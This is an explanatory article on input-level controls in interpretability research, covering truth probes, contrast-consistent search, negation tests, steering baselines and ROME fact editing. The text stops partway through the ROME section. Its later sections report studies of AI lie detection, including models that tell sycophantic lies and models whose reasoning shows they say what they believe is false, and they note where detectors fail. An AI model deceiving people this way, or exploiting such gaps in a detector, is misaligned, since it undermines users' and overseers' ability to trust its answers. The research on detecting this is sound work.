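# Cheap behavioral controls that overturned mechanistic stories in interpretability

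## What a mechanistic claim asserts and how a change of input tests it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behavior by what happens inside it. The network is now usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A mechanistic claim is a statement that a named internal part or state of a model produces a given behavior, such as that one vector makes it refuse requests or that a handful of components retrieves the capital of France. Researchers mostly test such claims by reading or editing the model's internal numbers.

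Input-level controls take less work. They change only the model's input text, or use only that text, to see whether a simpler explanation fits the result. They look for a confound, meaning a property that varies with the one under study and could produce the same result.

### The parts that claims name

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. The numbers at any layer are called the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so "layer 16" in a paper about that model refers to the activations halfway through. The word "bank" has different activations in "the river bank" and "the savings bank" because the layers mix in information from earlier words.

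The list of numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and a direction is a vector in that space that researchers take to represent a concept. For example, subtracting the average activations on rude requests from the average on polite ones gives a candidate "politeness" direction.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) describes one trained on "China is bigger than the Vatican", labeled "true", and "Russia is smaller than Hungary", labeled "false". The probe receives only the activations for each sentence, not the words.

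A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to represent a model's activations using a few active components out of many thousands. Researchers then name each component, called a feature, after the text that activates it. For example, they label a feature "bridges" if it responds to passages about bridges.

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to see how the output changes. For example, adding a "refusal" vector can make a model turn down a harmless request for a recipe. In concept injection, the experimenter steers with a concept's vector and then asks the model whether it notices anything.

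A circuit is a small set of components that carry out one task together. In the induction circuit, two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) together continue a pattern from earlier in the prompt.

### Present, used and rightly named

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition of a feature, whose activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Much of the evidence in the literature meets only one of these conditions, and even meeting both doesn't establish that the researcher has picked the right concept. It helps to distinguish three claims.

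The weakest claim is that the activations contain information about a property. A probe that predicts the property well on new text supports this claim. That is a modest result, because the model computes its activations from the text, so what is easy to tell from the text is usually easy to tell from the activations, and training may have little to do with it. In a demonstration from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe on the activations of BERT, an early language model, predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance even though every weight in the model is random.

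Saying that a model uses information is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can decode it, and testing the stronger claim requires changing the activations and observing the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions inside an image model that counts objects. In the final layer, probes accurately recover the count from the tokens that cover the objects, but swapping in different activations there no longer affects the answer. In the middle layers, the swap changes the answer, although probes recover little information about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for SAE features in a language model. Changing some features shifts a probe's output but not the model's true-or-false answer, while changing a shared group of features shifts both.

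Even if a model uses the information, that information may not be about the concept named in the paper's title. Friedman and Duede note that "reasonable" or "widely believed by experts" could fit the labels in a true-or-false dataset about as well as "true" does.

Accuracy cannot settle this, for a reason that Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, puts in a few lines. Let T be 1 when the target concept is present in a text and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for some nuisance, such as a formatting habit. Consider two scores:

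s₁ = T  and  s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1.

On s₂, every text with T = 1 scores at least 1, and every text with T = 0 scores at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank all positives above all negatives. Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative (0.5 is guessing). Both detectors reach an AUROC of 1, however T and N are mixed in the test data. But only s₂ changes when N changes and T is held fixed, and even a balanced test set would not reveal that difference.

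Philosophers had already drawn a version of this division. Harding (2023) proposes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information for its task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats the third condition as redundant for its purposes, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it.

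*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. If activations at a layer predict refusal, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested. Neither finding establishes that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector that works a "control handle", and it may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally take.

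### Four kinds of input-level control

The most direct control changes a suspected cue and holds the meaning fixed. If a sarcasm probe actually detects exclamation marks, its score should drop sharply when someone deletes the marks from sarcastic sentences. The reverse control keeps the exclamation marks but makes the sentences sincere. The score should then be low if the probe detects sarcasm, but stay high if it detects punctuation.

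Klein ran both tests on restaurant reviews, with probes for whether the reviewer liked the service. In the training data, opinions of the food and of the service agreed nine times out of ten. Rewriting only the opinion of the service moved the score of every near-best probe, meaning those statistically tied with the most accurate one, by 84 to 119 percent of the gap between bad and good service. The probes therefore appear to pass that test. Rewriting only the opinion of the food should not have moved their scores, but it did, by 54 to 83 percent of that gap on Qwen2.5-7B and by 25 to 63 percent on Gemma-2-9B. Placebo edits, which swapped neutral words for synonyms, barely moved the scores.

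Two language models judged whether each food edit had left the opinion of the service unchanged, and both accepted only 41 percent of the edits. Even so, the training data seems to be the main source of the shift, because the shift shrank considerably when Klein trained the probes on data in which the two opinions were unrelated.

One control for steering is to ask an unrelated question under the same intervention. Suppose a vector makes a model answer "yes" more often to "Are you conscious?" The experimenter leaves the vector in place and asks whether triangles are round. If the model answers "yes" more often to that question too, the vector pushes toward the word "yes", and the first result is little evidence of an effect specific to consciousness.

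The remaining control is a text-only baseline, a predictor given the same text as the interpretability method but none of the activations. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built one from word counts for a test set that several groups use to study whether models register that they are being tested. It reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. A high score on this set is therefore weak evidence for anything deeper than surface form. The result does not prove that the probes in those studies rely on the same words, and Noël points out that the comparison with them is uneven, because the baseline was trained on labels from the set and the probes were not.

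### A perfect score that favors neither explanation

An invented example illustrates the logic behind these controls. A researcher collects 500 exam-style test prompts with numbered options and 500 chatty prompts from real users. A probe separates the two sets perfectly. The researcher concludes that the probe detects purpose, that is, whether a prompt comes from a test. A colleague suspects that it detects layout.

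The way to weigh a result between two explanations is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(result, if the probe reads layout) / P(result, if the probe reads purpose).

The result multiplies the odds between the two explanations by this ratio. A layout reader would probably separate the 1,000 prompts perfectly, and so would a purpose reader. If the chance is 0.95 for each, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Another thousand prompts of the same two kinds would not help distinguish the explanations, however high the score.

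The colleague rewrites 200 new requests from real users as exam questions. The requests still serve a user's purpose but are now laid out like a test, so the two explanations predict different probe results. Before running the probe, the two of them write down both predictions.

| Result | Chance if it reads layout | Chance if it reads purpose | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score on the original 1,000 prompts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
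| Probe marks more than 160 of the 200 rewrites as tests | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Probe marks 40 to 160 as tests | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Probe marks fewer than 40 as tests | 0.02 | 0.85 | about 1/43 |

The probe labels 184 as tests. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, the odds are now 18 to 1 in favor of layout, a probability of about 95 percent. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favor of purpose would now favor layout by 4.5 to 1.

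One person wrote all 200 rewrites to one template, so a quirk of the template would affect them all. It would therefore be wrong to multiply their evidence as if they were independent. Noël found something similar in real data, where adding test items made a probe's score only slightly more reliable and adding differently worded prompts helped much more.

A defender of purpose could reasonably reply that the state may still stand for "this is a test", and that the exam layout triggered it by mistake. People make the same mistake, and on Harding's account a state is a representation partly because it can be wrong in this way. If the reply is right, 0.05 was too low, and raising it to 0.30 would reduce the ratio from 18 to 3.

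To answer the reply, the colleague has to change the meaning and keep the layout, using chatty prompts that come from a test and make this clear in chatty words. Only a probe that tracks purpose should respond to these prompts. On the exam-style rewrites alone, a probe that tracks purpose but also responds to layout would give similar results to one that tracks only layout.

### Control tasks and selectivity

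Worries about what a probe has learned are older than today's chatbots. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and with probes that read each word's part of speech from its activations. They suspected that a flexible probe could simply memorize which words are usually nouns. So they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45 and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared. No linguistic knowledge helps with this control task, and a probe can do well on it only by memorizing. Selectivity is the difference:

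selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random tags, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. Accuracy on real tags alone would barely distinguish the two probes. The check also complicated a comparison between ELMo's layers. With the linear probe, the first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to pick up in the first layer, so its small lead in accuracy may have little to do with grammar.

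Later papers questioned how control tasks are built. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, which makes the task easy and unlike language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem in practice, because selectivity would have ranked one method last for scoring 74.48 percent on random tags, even though it did well on the paper's other checks.

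Control tasks have a more basic limitation for the confounds at issue here, because random labels break the link between text and cue as well as the link between text and concept. If the 1,000 exam and chat prompts are given random labels, a probe that reads only layout falls to 50 percent on new prompts. This gives it a high selectivity of 50 points, even though it still reads only layout. Control tasks catch a probe that memorizes, but not one that has learned a real pattern but been given the wrong name. They also don't test whether the model uses what the probe finds. Noël adds that they do not carry over unchanged to directions computed by subtracting averages, because such a direction is not trained on the set used to score it, and a flexible probe is no longer the concern.

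A control task can work better if it targets a specific confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other.

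### Random directions, the companion test for steering

Steering results can mislead much as a memorizing probe does, because a large enough push in any direction may disturb a model and change its answers. A random-direction control repeats the experiment with random vectors of the same size. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering increased the intended behavior by an average of 0.124, while random vectors of equal length increased it by 0.001. Vectors from shuffled labels did no better than random ones, and neither did vectors chosen to disturb the model equally on unrelated prompts.

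Comparing a steered model only with the unsteered one can mislead, because random vectors can also change behavior. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the behavior under study by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. The real direction was still 24 and 34 points above the random one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that some larger Qwen models drift toward English under random vectors, so a vector for "English" has to shift them further than random vectors do.

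Beating random vectors is fairly easy, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random vector is almost perpendicular to the real one. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a vector meant to stop a model from telling users what they want to hear. They measured its effect on a logit difference, the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for another, before conversion to probabilities. The vector moved that difference by 4.23, more than any of 320 random vectors did. Luo and colleagues then rebuilt the vector 320 times from the same pairs of examples, flipping at random which member of each pair counted as positive. Four of the rebuilt vectors beat the original, enough for it to fail the threshold they had fixed in advance. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so this stricter test partly compared the vector with itself.

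Neither kind of comparison shows what a vector represents. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. With those letters, the vectors shifted the model's answers by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. They then kept the same vectors but reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The shift toward the old letters was 3.00, and the shift toward the intended meanings was −0.33. Much of the apparent change in judgment was a preference for a letter, but on another dataset, of everyday moral judgments, the vectors followed meaning more than letters.

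### Four outcomes

A control refutes a claim when it produces a result that the claim excludes and a confound explains. On the social-norms questions, a control refutes the claim that Gao and colleagues' vectors push toward the intended judgment regardless of which letter labels it. A control weakens a claim when part of the effect remains, but is smaller or holds under narrower conditions than the claim implied. For example, Klein's "service" probes track opinions of the food as well as the service. A claim is "left undetermined" when both explanations made the result about equally likely, as with the perfect score on exam and chat prompts, or when a flaw in the control could account for the result. A claim survives when it predicted the result and the rival explanation predicted something else. The probes for chains of reasoning survived a test of whether they read only position, but that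 test does not rule out every other confound.

Each verdict applies only to the claim tested. If a probe turns out to detect layout, the claim about purpose fails, but the activations certainly contain information about layout, and the model may well use it.

The following sections include only cases in which a control mattered, so counting them would overestimate the failure rate of interpretability research. *Position* (2026), an audit of ten interpretability papers, gives the same warning about its own hand-picked sample. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supports. They attributed this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, and they did not rerun the experiments.

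## Truth directions tested with irrelevant words and negated sentences

A language model can output a false sentence even when its activations contain enough information to identify it as false. In 2022 and 2023, two groups reported ways to recover that information, one with labeled examples and one without. When other researchers later put irrelevant words into the prompts or added "not" to the sentences, both methods often detected something other than truth.

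### Two early claims

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by taking a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They trained a small neural network to label statements as true or false from the activations at one layer. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about particular topics.

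At the best layer, the classifier's average accuracy was 71 percent for OPT-6.7b and 83 percent for LLaMA2-7b, where guessing gives 50. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labeled examples and asking it directly gave 54 percent. Azaria and Mitchell concluded that language models "possess an internal representation of statement accuracy". They also retrained the classifier on shuffled labels. Its accuracy on its own training data fell from 86.4 to 62.5 percent, so it was not just memorizing. Like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, this check cannot detect when a classifier has learned a real pattern other than the one researchers think it learned.

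In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels, because people cannot always judge whether a model's output is true. CCS relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question. They argued that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy", so a direction with those properties should reveal what the model knows.

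### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". One of them is true, but CCS uses no label showing which. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records the activations at the last token of each.

The two sets of activations differ trivially because one comes from texts that end in "Yes" and the other from texts that end in "No". Burns and colleagues therefore subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". After this normalization, both sets have the same average.

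A linear probe then turns each normalized activation into a number p between 0 and 1, which should be the probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all questions:

L = (p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would achieve that without distinguishing anything, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one probability is close to 0.

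| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and the answer is "yes" if the average is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe's reported accuracy cannot fall below 50 percent.

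Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2 percent after a correction for bias toward one answer, and logistic regression, a standard classifier that uses labels, averaged 83.7 percent. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the model UnifiedQA by starting its prompts with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while that of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. They noted that correctly answered questions in the same place had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy only because it was unusual. This weakens the result as evidence that CCS can find correct answers in a model even when its output is wrong.

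### Any yes-or-no property reaches zero loss

Let h be any property of a question that is either 1 or 0. It need have nothing to do with the answer. Suppose the probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

(h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0.

For every question, either h or 1 − h is 0, so the second term, min(h, 1 − h)², is also 0. The loss is therefore 0, and the averaged prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h.

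For example, let h be 1 when a question has an odd number of words. "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" both have three words, so the probe outputs "yes" for both with zero loss, even though the second answer is wrong.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this result and a more general one in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Using a slightly corrected version of the loss, they showed that for any CCS probe and any other pattern of yes and no answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with exactly the same loss.

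The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can express only what some direction in the activations encodes, and perhaps no direction encodes whether the number of words is odd. Among the properties a linear probe can express, training may find the most prominent one. If that were truth, CCS would work in practice even though its loss gives no reason to expect it to, and its average accuracy of 71.2 percent suggests that it sometimes does. Showing that the gap in the argument mattered required finding a property other than truth that CCS actually learns.

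### Stray words and an invented expert

Farquhar and colleagues first used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They made two prompts from each review, one stating that its sentiment was "positive" and the other that it was "negative". They then added an irrelevant word to the end of both prompts, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights.

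CCS scored well on sentiment with the original prompts. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt, its accuracy fell to 50 percent, the level of chance. They then scored the same probes on which word the prompt ended in. The results formed two clusters, with a substantial number of probes at 100 percent.

They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and a standard clustering method. Neither uses logical consistency, but both also scored highly on the extra word. CCS and PCA gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Burns and colleagues had already reported that a PCA version of their method averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, against 71.2 for CCS. The consistency loss seems to have added little to what was already prominent in the activations.

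Real datasets rarely contain random words like "Banana", so the next experiment used a more natural distractor. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion with high accuracy and did poorly on the actual sentiment, and this time the results did not split into two clusters. Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe might only detect whether the last "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matches the one in the sentence about Alice, and they did not claim that it represents her opinion.

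A third experiment removed that cue. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because Alice dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would give. On other topics they stayed accurate.

The effect depended on the model and the method. In T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training to follow instructions, CCS tracked Alice's opinion only after the prompt repeated it several times. In the topic task, PCA and clustering still found the right answers despite "Banana" and "Shed". Logistic regression with labels worked well in every experiment, so the activations contained the right answer. The experiments therefore refute the claim that logical consistency picks out knowledge, but not the weaker claim that a probe can decode the answer.

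*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalization step because the most prominent feature left after the usual one may not be knowledge. Better normalization might deal with irrelevant words, but Farquhar and colleagues expected a harder problem to remain. A capable model can simulate what other people believe, and those beliefs are about as consistent as its own knowledge.

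### Adding "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods with an even simpler change. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on the larger model LLaMA 30b and negated statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", for example. A classifier that detects truth should give the negated statement the opposite label and stay about as accurate. The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers, in percent.

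| Topic | Plain statements | Negations, after training on plain statements only | Negations, after adding negations from the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83 | 37–41 | 53–60 |
| Companies | 72–77 | 43–56 | 57–63 |

A classifier whose answers on negated sentences were unrelated to truth would score about 50 percent. One that scores well below that, such as 37 percent, must be using something whose relation to truth often reverses when "not" appears. An obvious candidate is the association between words. "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in "Paris is not in France", which is false, as in "Paris is in France", which is true. A classifier that detects association would label both sentences true and be wrong about the negated one.

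Azaria and Mitchell had included two negated sentences among their illustrations, "Humans don't need water" and "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress". Both are false, and their classifier correctly gave both a low score, but a classifier that gave every negated sentence a low score would have done just as well. Only a true negated sentence could have distinguished the two classifiers.

The last column of the table is weaker evidence than it seems. In the test on scientific facts, Levinstein and Herrmann added only 550 negations to about 16,000 plain statements, so a classifier could ignore "not" during training with little effect on its training accuracy.

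The CCS test used a sentence and its negation as the two texts in each pair. The probes reached a very low loss, between 0.003 and 0.013, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 percent, where 50 is the lowest possible score. At two of the three layers, they gave plain sentences an average of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04, whether or not the sentences were true, so they were detecting the word "not". Normalization, which was meant to prevent this, failed because it only equalizes averages. That hides the difference from a linear probe, but these probes had a hidden layer.

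Burns and colleagues mostly used longer prompts from existing datasets, so this result does not overturn their accuracy figures. But it shows that training actually finds a second property, besides stray words, that satisfies the loss.

### Truth directions from plain and negated statements together

One reply to these results was that the activations did represent truth, but researchers had trained their probes on the wrong mixture of sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote simple statements with a fixed form, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", and a negated version of each. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for plain statements was roughly opposite to the direction for negated statements. The two directions were at right angles in deeper layers and lined up in the layers after those.

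Marks and Tegmark suggested that the model has one feature for truth and another for close association. They also measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it, which was 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. They addressed the problem by training on both kinds of statement together, so that a feature that reverses under negation no longer helps. By editing the model's activations, they also made it treat false statements as true and true ones as false, which is evidence that the model uses this information.

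Levinstein and Herrmann took their activations from late layers, where the directions for Marks and Tegmark's statements agreed. The choice of layer alone therefore probably doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers failed, although the two studies also used different models and statements.

In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, turned the idea of two features into an explanation of the negation failure. The definitions in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) make the arithmetic easy to follow. Let t_A be the average activation of true plain statements minus that of false ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated statements. Then define

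t_G = (t_A + t_N)/2  and  t_P = (t_A − t_N)/2.

The vector t_G is what the two kinds of statement share, and t_P is the part that changes sign when "not" appears. Now take the direction t_A, learned from plain statements, and use it to score negated ones. The average gap between true and false statements is the dot product

t_A · t_N = (t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If the shared part, t_G, is longer than t_P, the probe still tends to rank true negated statements above false ones. If the two parts are equally long, t_A and t_N are at right angles and the average gap between true and false negated statements is zero. If t_P is longer, the probe gets the order backward, which would give scores below chance like those Levinstein and Herrmann reported. Using t_G alone avoids the problem because the part that changes sign cancels out.

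A classifier built on this idea was 94 percent accurate on simple statements, according to a summary of *Truth is universal*. It reached 95 percent on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression and 73 percent for CCS. One author conceded that the shared direction might still be a combination of other features and needed testing on many more kinds of text.

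That concession matters because training on both plain and negated statements removes only the confounds whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. Levinstein and Herrmann, like Friedman and Duede, named common belief as something a truth direction might represent instead of truth, and common belief correlates with truth in both forms. Distinguishing truth from common belief would require statements that are true but widely doubted, or false but widely believed.

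### Other changes of wording

When a probe fails on new wording, the activations may no longer separate true statements from false ones, or they may separate them along a different direction. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) distinguished these cases by training new probes on each altered version of the statements. Negation did not lower the scores of a new nonlinear probe, so they concluded that the negation failure came from the original probe rather than the model's activations.

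Fresh probes did score lower after other changes, including typos, stray punctuation, translation into French or Spanish, and "Yoda" word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have." Among ten models, probe scores fell the most for Llama 3.1 70B as the text became less probable, and barely fell for Gemma-3 4B. Haller and colleagues took these drops as evidence that models learn shallow knowledge tied to familiar phrasing.

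Alternatively, garbled statements may be harder for the model to process, as they would be for a person. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B directly whether the altered statements were true, its answers got worse even faster than the probes did. The fall was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly, but it had answered those in their original wording.

A fixed direction can fail on much smaller changes in wording. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an "honesty" direction in models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions but between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases, even those that only replaced individual words. A newly fitted direction might have done better on the paraphrases, but the original one evidently depended on how the questions were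 phrased.

Studies disagree on whether truth probes transfer between tasks. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that they generally fail on tasks they were not trained for. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than probes trained on MMLU itself. The choice of training data may account for part of the disagreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes trained on medical statements in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) scored 0.818 on statements about cities, while probes trained on statements about cities scored 0.624 on medical statements.

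*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found a similar dependence in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on another kind of lie, called "expectation-inverted", scored about 0.28 on the original five types, well below chance, much as probes trained on plain statements had done on negations. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so, as with negation, failed transfer did not mean that no shared direction existed. But this result does not show how well the probe would do on a type it was not trained on.

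### From true statements to lies

As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that activations contain information about whether simple statements are true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so separating them from false ones helps a model predict what comes next. A one-layer model trained on text with this pattern first memorized individual facts and later developed a direction that separated true from false.

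However, a model does not necessarily use this information when it answers. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested plain and negated statements on six base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, and on their assistant versions. Probes decoded truth almost perfectly in all of them, but several base models answered questions about the negated statements poorly. The later assistant training corrected those answers.

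In their title, Azaria and Mitchell make the stronger claim that the internal state reveals lying, but the evidence for it is much weaker. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) notes that a probe trained on bare factual statements can perform poorly when the same model is chatting with a user. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes that fail because their training examples came from the wrong context. Probes trained on mixed contexts recovered truth perfectly from the same activations, so the activations did contain the information. This result is little help to someone who has to choose training examples without knowing how the model will lie.

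Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models whose written reasoning shows that they believe the opposite of what they say. Detectors that use activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models when the lies were prompted, but their performance dropped sharply on these 13 models. Only a judge that reads the written reasoning still performed well, with an accuracy of 0.82 averaged over lies and honest answers. Part of its lead comes from Cooney choosing only models that revealed their beliefs in that reasoning. Cooney concluded that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

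## Stored facts and circuits tested with changed prompts

Truth probes read information from a model's activations without showing which components put it there. Other researchers have made claims about the components themselves. Some proposed that a model stores each fact in particular neurons or middle-layer weights, where researchers can edit it. Others identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that fills in a missing name. They supported these claims by changing the components and observing the effect on the output, which is better evidence than a probe gives of what the model uses. But much of that evidence came from a narrow range of prompt wordings, and tests with other wordings produced evidence against parts of both claims.

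### Tracing a fact through the layers

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which of these supply "Seattle" when GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

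1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the answer depends on information in that activation.

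Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the last token of the subject's name brought back 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The last layers at the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt.

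*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) had already proposed a narrower location, a handful of MLP neurons per fact. The paper scores each neuron by gradually raising its activation from zero to its usual value and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responds. It calls the neurons that score highly across many prompts for the same fact "knowledge neurons". Suppressing them weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. All the tests used fill-in-the-blank sentences, a limitation the paper acknowledges.

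### A rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by trying to overwrite facts. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats one weight matrix W in a middle-layer MLP as a lookup table. The input vector k is a key, and the output vector Wk is the value stored under it. Editing the model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris takes three steps.

The researcher first finds the key for "Space Needle" by running the model on 50 short random texts that end in the name and averaging the vectors that enter W at its last token. Call this average k\*. The next step is to search for an output vector v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" when the MLP produces it at that token. The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, the researcher changes the weights:

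W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

The matrix C records how keys vary together in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) = v\*, so the old key now retrieves the new value. The edit is "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column times a single row. In the simple case where C is the identity matrix, any other key k has its value shifted by

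(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*·k)/(k\*·k\*).

A key at right angles to k\* is unaffected, and one that overlaps it by half gets half the shift.

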